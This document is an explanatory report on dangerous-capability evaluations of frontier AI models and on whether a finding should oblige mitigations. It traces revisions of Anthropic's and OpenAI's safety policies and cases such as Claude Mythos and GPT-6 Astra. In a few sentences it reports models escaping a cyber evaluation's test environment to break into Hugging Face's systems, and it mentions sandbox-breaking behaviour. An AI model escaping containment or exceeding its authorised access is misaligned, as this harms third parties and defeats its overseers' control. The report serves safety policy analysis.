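# Whether dangerous-capability evaluations of AI systems should require mitigations once a risk is found

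## What a dangerous-capability evaluation finds and what it leaves undecided

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could contribute to severe harm, either because someone misuses the model or because the model acts outside its developer's control. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. Most of the testing concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Since September 2023, several developers have also published policies that tie the results to precautions.

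The quality of a test does not determine whether a positive result should oblige anyone to reduce the danger. Companies, legislators and regulators have answered that question very differently.

### How an evaluation works

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the evaluation of an existing model into four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the fourth step is to "trigger an action". For example, a developer might want to know whether its new model could help a criminal gang break into a company's network and hold the data to ransom.

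Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm and how. For example, a gang might find a way into a computer system, gain administrator rights, and copy the files. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes similar work, in which the company studied several high-impact attacks, estimated with outside experts what each step cost the attacker, and asked how far AI could reduce that cost.

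Evaluators also use stand-in tasks because they don't want to let a model attack a real company. They isolate the model during these tests, but isolation can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string of text. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's early test suite, Phuong (2024) acknowledged that people had designed these puzzles mainly for entertainment and training, and that the suite still lacked very difficult ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a low score on a stand-in is reassuring only if a model that fails it would also fail at the real attack. The score proves little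 if an attacker could get in by a route that the puzzles don't cover.

In the third step, elicitation, evaluators draw out the model's best performance. They may use a version without refusal training, write better prompts, or connect the model to tools that run code. According to Phuong, a few weeks of this work raised scores by about 30%. A patient gang could do the same work, so a test that skips it understates what the gang could get from the model.

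Suppose the model solves 30 of 50 challenges at first and 40 after elicitation. The number means little until the developer compares it with a threshold, a capability level fixed in advance at which some policy or law calls for a response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of Meta's cyber thresholds, which concerns automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected by best practice. Deciding whether a model that solves 40 of 50 challenges has reached that threshold takes judgement. The wording of thresholds often makes the decision harder. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), many leave it unclear whether the developer is assessing the model's raw ability or what a particular kind of attacker, novice or expert, could do with it.

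Some developers therefore set a warning threshold below the main one. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's own document, reports that the model reached the company's cyber "alert threshold" but not its Critical Capability Level, the point at which Google sees a heightened risk of severe harm. Other results are even less definite. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 either that a new model had triggered an early warning or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. For policy purposes, both kinds of result count as findings, where a finding is a recorded result that the capability is present or that testers cannot rule it out.

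### Capability, risk and residual risk

A capability is something the model can do, while the risk depends on who uses it, with what resources, and against what defences. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An experienced gang already has tools, money and a way of collecting ransom, so the model may only save it time. A beginner may gain far more from the same model and still lack something essential. The model's evaluation score is 40 out of 50 in both cases, and it is the same for the company's own security staff, who could use the same skill to find and close the holes first.

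Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied mitigations, which can be anything that lowers the risk, such as refusal training, monitoring, limited access, stronger security, delay or withdrawal. To estimate it, testers need results from two versions of the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines the pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures, which refuses nothing. The post-mitigation model has gone through refusal training or sits behind filters, and is normally the one the public uses. If a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal together, an unmitigated version may never have existed, in which case the developer has to build one for the test.

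Tests on the first version estimate what an attacker could do with unrestricted access, for instance after stealing the model's weights (the parameters that make it work) or finding a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals). Tests on the second estimate what an attacker could do through the restricted service. This estimate is a minimum because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Bowen and colleagues combine the two results as follows.

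| | Model consistently refuses harmful requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Minimal risk; probably safe to offer as a hosted service or to release openly | May be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe as a restricted service; no open release, and strong protection against theft | No deployment of any kind until safeguards improve |

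In the ransom example, the model solved 40 of 50 challenges before mitigation and refused nearly all of them afterwards. The developer therefore has a case for offering the model through a monitored service, but not for an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the parameters. A gang could then remove the refusals and recover the model that solved 40 challenges. The developer needs results from both versions to make both decisions.

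Outsiders have often seen results for only one version of a model, either with or without its safety mitigations. Bowen and colleagues found that Google published tests of only the mitigated version of Gemini 1.5, while Anthropic published results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but not for the mitigated ones. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Independent evaluators mostly tested mitigated versions, possibly because companies gave them nothing else.

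### Where the decision enters

The first three steps in Barnett and Thiergart's list are measurement, and the fourth is a rule that somebody has to adopt. A result of forty out of fifty doesn't determine whether the developer should publish it, add monitoring, cancel the release or file it away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "if-then commitments" for company promises that link a capability level to a response. An evaluation provides evidence of whether a system has reached that level, but a policy, contract or statute sets the response.

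The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates two decisions in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): whether a model has reached a threshold, and which safeguards are enough once it has. People can agree entirely on the first and still disagree on the second.

The possible consequences of a finding run from weak to strong:

- **Nothing.** The developer learns that its model could help the gang and carries on.
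- **Disclosure.** It must report or publish the finding, and need do no more.
- **Reasons.** It may release the model unchanged, but has to explain in writing why it thinks that acceptable.
- **Mitigation.** It must reduce the risk, say by blocking requests for attack code and restricting the strongest version to vetted security firms.
- **A stop.** It may not release the model, or may not continue training it, for as long as the risk stays too high.

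A stop is the most severe form of mitigation. It deserves a separate entry because it is the only consequence on the list that can make the developer lose the whole product.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulation at the top of this range. They would halt development if evaluations show a sufficiently high probability of danger, or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests, such as the assumption that the puzzles are a fair stand-in for real attacks. Under the second condition, a regulator could stop a model that had passed every test. A milder version of this idea, the precautionary trigger, applies the mitigation when testers cannot rule out the capability, even if they have not proved that the model has it. How much sense either rule makes depends partly on how often evaluations miss a dangerous capability and how often they report one that the model lacks.

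Two rules that look equally strong on paper can work quite differently. Six questions, which apply equally well to hospitals, bank regulators and AI companies, help identify the differences.

1. **What triggers a response?** It might be a score, an expert judgement, or a failure to exclude the danger.
2. **Who decides?** The developer's own executives may rule on whether the trigger applies, or an outside body may.
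3. **What must follow?** This is the place on the list above, and how precisely the rule describes the required measure.
4. **By when?** The deadline may fall before further training, before release, or at some point after release.
5. **Who checks?** Someone other than the developer may verify the finding, the mitigation, both or neither.
6. **What exceptions exist?** A developer might, for example, escape the duty because a rival already sells an equally capable model.

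### What company policies promise

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the broadest promise so far, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four more companies joined later. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They continue to develop and deploy a model only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", if mitigations cannot achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

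That appears to be a duty to stop, but it applies to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. A company may therefore still sell a model with an alarming score if its safeguards are good enough. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and assesses its own residual risk. The commitments are voluntary, and signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

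The signatories were to publish safety policies showing how they met the commitments. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, when METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared the policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each.

| Element | Policies containing it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Mitigations on deployment | 12 |
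| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Intention to elicit full capabilities | 7 |

Every company promised some mitigation, but three (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) did so without capability thresholds that METR could identify. Six had conditions for halting both deployment and development, and only Cohere had no conditions for halting either.

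The count shows only that a clause exists, though, and clauses in the same row vary widely in strength. Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it encountered a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA is counted in the row on halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but it does not say when a pause would be necessary.

Stelling and colleagues, in a study from the organisation SaferAI, tried to grade how firm the promises were. They scored the same twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies got lower marks for writing "may consider" than for writing "will". The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the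 first three groups, another scored governance, and two others reviewed the results.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criterion closest to a duty to stop is a clear policy of putting development on hold when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50% on it, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. Even xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

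The policies are weakest on two of the six questions, the trigger and checking. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" without conditions that an outsider could verify. Executives mostly make the final decisions. The promises on timing are firmer. Amazon, for example, promised not to deploy a model over its threshold until adequate safeguards were in place. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that companies often rely on proprietary internal tests, which makes it difficult for a third party to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

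Exceptions are a less obvious problem. Several policies measured danger relative to what competitors' models could already do, or allowed a company to relax its safeguards if a rival had gone ahead without them. The developer in the ransom example could then justify releasing its model by arguing that the gang already has a comparable one, and each model released this way becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

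The grades should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues read only the published policies, so the grades underrate companies whose careful internal practice is thinly documented and overrate those that ignore their own good policies. They also deliberately used a demanding standard, taken from industries with decades of accidents to learn from. And SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Still, the low marks for vague wording depend little on the standard, since anyone can read the clauses and see how much discretion they leave the companies.

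Some of those clauses have already changed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes newer, lower capability levels at which assessment and mitigation begin, before a model reaches a critical level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy earned the top score, but in February 2026 the company removed its unilateral promises to pause in version 3.0. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

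## Anthropic's rules on what must follow a finding

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The early versions came close to requiring the company to reduce a risk once an evaluation had found it. Anthropic has since applied that rule to a model it was unsure about, replaced the rule with a weaker one, and held back another model because of a danger the policy did not cover.

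### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called these AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic kept that promise in its policy through three revisions. In its summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards would keep the risk at an acceptable level. Including training matters because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a company's own staff can misuse it.

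The triggers were less stable. At first, Anthropic required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. The company explained that the abilities it originally had in mind would not justify the next safety level. That may well have been correct, but it also means that Anthropic could cancel a requirement by deciding that its trigger had been set too low.

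Version 2.0 also changed the testing. Instead of fixing its evaluations in advance, Anthropic now required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, reasoning that fixed tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Full assessments, previously due every three months, became due after six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic also dropped a rule about how much computing power testers should use for elicitation. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from an adversary.

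When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had also left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other things, that the policy needed more flexibility. Because the policy was voluntary, Anthropic could decide for itself how serious its breaches were and whether to change the rules it had broken.

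### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary trigger

On the same day in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under its existing ASL-2 protections and Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. It chose these levels after evaluating the models under its policy. The main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially whether a model could significantly help someone with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

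In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4's capabilities required the ASL-3 standard. Its policy still required stronger safeguards, because the rule applied both when a model reached a threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

This precautionary trigger required stronger safeguards even if testers could not tell whether a model's advice about a pathogen would get a novice much closer to a weapon. Not every new model triggered the rule, and Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level.

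Precautionary findings are easy to misreport. According to a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, TIME wrote that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build bioweapons. That is close to Anthropic's account, but it makes an unresolved question sound more like a confirmed capability.

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

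In deployment, Anthropic was most concerned about "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. It installed classifiers, separate AI systems that block harmful exchanges as they happen, and used more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards. It gave some users unfiltered access, which legitimate researchers may need. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that, as a security measure, Anthropic limited outbound traffic to make it harder to steal a complete set of weights. The files are very large, so capping how fast data can leave gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

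Anthropic could act before releasing Opus 4 because it had started preparing early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how work on the new standard began when the company's latest model at the time, Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need it. Without that preparation, the same finding would have forced Anthropic to delay Opus 4 or break its promise.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective on 14 May, removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers whom ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by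 one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable for a threshold about novices, but Anthropic made its obligation easier to meet just before it fell due, and it didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

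An appendix about competitors still contains Anthropic's promises to delay. These promises depend on a model being "highly capable", which in practice means that it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
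| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies if one close competitor is careless, or if a model could help build a biological weapon but falls short of the research threshold. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about rivals, so doubt about them releases Anthropic from the duty, whereas in 2025 doubt about Opus 4 had the opposite effect. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations has arisen.

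In its old policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It gave up this general promise mainly because of competition. It argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

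The second reason was technical. Anthropic no longer thought it could specify years ahead which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which controls would then be enough. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of a fixed list of controls. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument strong. A weak argument is also much harder for an outsider to identify than a control missing from a list, particularly when the company has removed some of the evidence.

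After readers pressed the company on pausing, version 3.1 made clear in April that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though any company can do that without a policy. The current text adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

Anthropic does promise an explanation in every case. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and why. For example, the August *Risk Report* (2026) addresses misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) with eight claims, including that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the argument might fail. Anthropic's general rule used to require it to stop and now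 requires it to give reasons, though it still plans particular mitigations at particular thresholds.

Later revisions changed who can check the reasons. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced who is guaranteed access to the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. This matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides something important.

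The six questions set out earlier show how much the policy changed in fourteen months.

| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | A model reaches a threshold, or Anthropic has not determined that it is sufficiently far below | Anthropic judges that it has crossed a threshold; for some thresholds, expected or plausible developments count |
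| Who decides? | Anthropic, with internal critique and outside expert input | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| What must follow? | Required safeguards, or no training or deployment | Planned safeguards for each threshold, and published reasons for going ahead |
| By when? | Before training or deployment continues | No general deadline for safeguards; a Risk Report every three to six months |
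| Who checks? | Mainly Anthropic | An outside reviewer in some cases, and a roughly annual third-party check that Anthropic followed its procedures |
| What exceptions exist? | None for rivals' conduct, by Anthropic's later account | No duty to delay outside the competitor situations above |

### The threshold for automated AI research

The new rules soon faced a test on their most important threshold. It is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean roughly an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a single year. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

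Anthropic found this hard to define. Version 3.1 clarified that the doubling referred to progress, not to researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 then excluded cases in which overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. A large contribution from AI would therefore not trigger the safeguards if it only offset a decline in other sources of progress.

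*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the relevant filings, recounts how Anthropic came to report that it had met the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97 and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

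One day earlier, the company had published a system card, its report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged there that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole research programme. But the blogger thezvi argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not confidently deny a doubling, given that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

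A trigger based on expectations lets a company act earlier than one that requires proof, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and the filing does not identify the models, the expected acceleration or the date. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drove the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

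The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic said in the filing that it was evaluating the implications. Its plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than the public participants in its reward scheme. Some of this was already under way. The company had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the jailbreak goal for its chemical and biological filters on 6 October. A finding changes less when some of the planned measures are already in place, although having them ready is clearly better than starting from nothing.

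An outside reviewer must now examine any Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold if Anthropic has made significant redactions. If the company will "imminently develop" such a model with no competitor close behind, its promise to delay would apply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

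### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected firms access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. This was a stronger response than the one for Opus 4, which Anthropic released to the public with filters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) did not require it. Version 3.1, then in force, had taken effect on 2 April. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 contains a threshold for cyberattacks, and the changelog doesn't list one in any version in between. The thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in sensitive settings, and automated research. If the developer in the ransom example had copied Anthropic's policy, a model's score of 40 out of 50 on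 hacking challenges would not by itself have triggered any requirement.

Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos Preview by choice. The decision shows that a developer may do more than its policy requires, but it offers less assurance about the next model. Because the rules set no cyber threshold, nobody could say in advance what level of skill would keep a model off the market, and Anthropic could lift the restriction without meeting any stated condition.

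Anthropic widened access within about two months. On 9 June, it released two forms of a more capable model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that passed risky questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned these safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government.

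Anthropic has kept changing what its filters block. From September the public version would search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but the filters still blocked riskier work and some legitimate requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters in November's Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than those in Fable 5.1, but still stopped penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the writing of attack code. Anthropic maintains, on its own evidence, that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the requests it stopped blocking were mostly harmless, and the change has helped users.

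The case for Glasswing is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with successive Claude models throughout 2026. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, and that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm reported that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

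These figures count the flaws found, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the update. The 1,829 vulnerabilities were also already public, so the test is weak evidence of how many unknown flaws Glasswing removed. Mozilla's experience is better evidence, because the bugs were in software that people use and became harder to find from one round to the next. But a browser maker with a large security staff probably repairs flaws faster than a hospital or a small utility, for which a few months of restricted access may not be enough.

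Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it judges how dangerous the model is, selects who may use it, and sells the access. Restricting a model reduces the company's sales, which makes the decision to restrict it more credible, but restricting it also advertises the model's power. The policy gives outsiders no cyber threshold for judging whether access was too narrow in April or too wide in November.

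### The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's firmest rules still concern chemical and biological weapons, the danger that led to the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic now uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

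Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for models that receive the first judgement. These protections include classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The promise does not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic expects the protections to meet its own recommendation for the industry, but does not guarantee that they will stop attackers who keep adapting.

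Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and a less capable model answers instead (Claude Opus 5 in the case of Fable 5.2). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted version through a verification programme. The mitigation therefore burdens honest biologists, who must either go through vetting or use a weaker model.

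Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had not reached CB-2, so it kept the biological safeguards of Fable 5 and added nothing further. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty". The 2025 rule would have required Anthropic to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, but version 3.4 has no such general requirement. The change may make little practical difference because the existing filters already cover so much of biology, but the company no longer has to treat unresolved doubt as a reason for stronger protection.

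Anthropic changed the threshold in May 2026, two weeks before the release of Fable 5. Version 3.0 had described models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough. Anthropic said this better reflected the threat. Because the new threshold requires more capability but less harm, it is not obvious whether it became easier or harder to reach.

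The tests of Mythos 5.2 in November show how much judgement the decision involves. Expert teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. According to passages thezvi quotes from the system card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

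CB-2 is about replacing the judgement of the best experts. The model evidently did not do that, though it saved experts a great deal of time. On that reading Anthropic's conclusion is sound, and thezvi agreed with it, but he complained that the company had not made clear what higher result would have changed its decision. If a threshold has no number, and each model scores only slightly above the last, models can easily cross it unnoticed because no single step looks decisive.

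If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends a stricter standard for every frontier developer whose models cross CB-2, but has not promised to meet that standard unilaterally. Under the standard, even a well-funded group should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND.

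## OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a written threshold for hacking ability. In August 2026 the company found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the highest level on its scale. OpenAI's policy calls for halting development at that level. The company began releasing Astra 27 days after this finding.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

The policy in force was the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

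In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that limit existing kinds of attack. For example, it might automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-protected target, which would let the gang in the ransom example attack many companies at once. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new form of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

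| Question | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | OpenAI judges from test scores and other evidence that a model has reached the level | The same judgement, or a forecast that the model will reach the level |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can overrule them | As for High |
| What must follow? | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised acts by the model | Safeguards that also cover development; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
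| By when? | Security during development; the other safeguards before public release or large-scale internal use | During development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Who checks? | OpenAI, with outside testers if it thinks them necessary | As for High |
| What exceptions exist? | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards | As for High |

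The rules for a Critical model start earlier because, quite apart from the danger of theft, it might act without authorisation before its release.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. The group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company decides for itself how much protection is enough, since the only test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so committed OpenAI to little. OpenAI listed example safeguards for High models, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, but none for Critical models.

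OpenAI can use the exception for rivals only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. When OpenAI introduced the exception, Fortune (2025) contrasted the prospect of releasing a "critical risk" model after a rival had done so with OpenAI's earlier refusal to release anything above "medium risk", but the conditions make the exception narrower than this contrast suggests. Rivals can also influence a decision without any announcement, because the advisory group routinely considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. In its public statements on Astra, OpenAI relied on its own safeguards and did not invoke the exception.

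### From suspicion to release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of ability. It paused internal work on Astra except where that work met stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights.

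OpenAI was already tightening its security because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI later described the pause as a response to the July attack, so it can't be attributed entirely to the Astra finding. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

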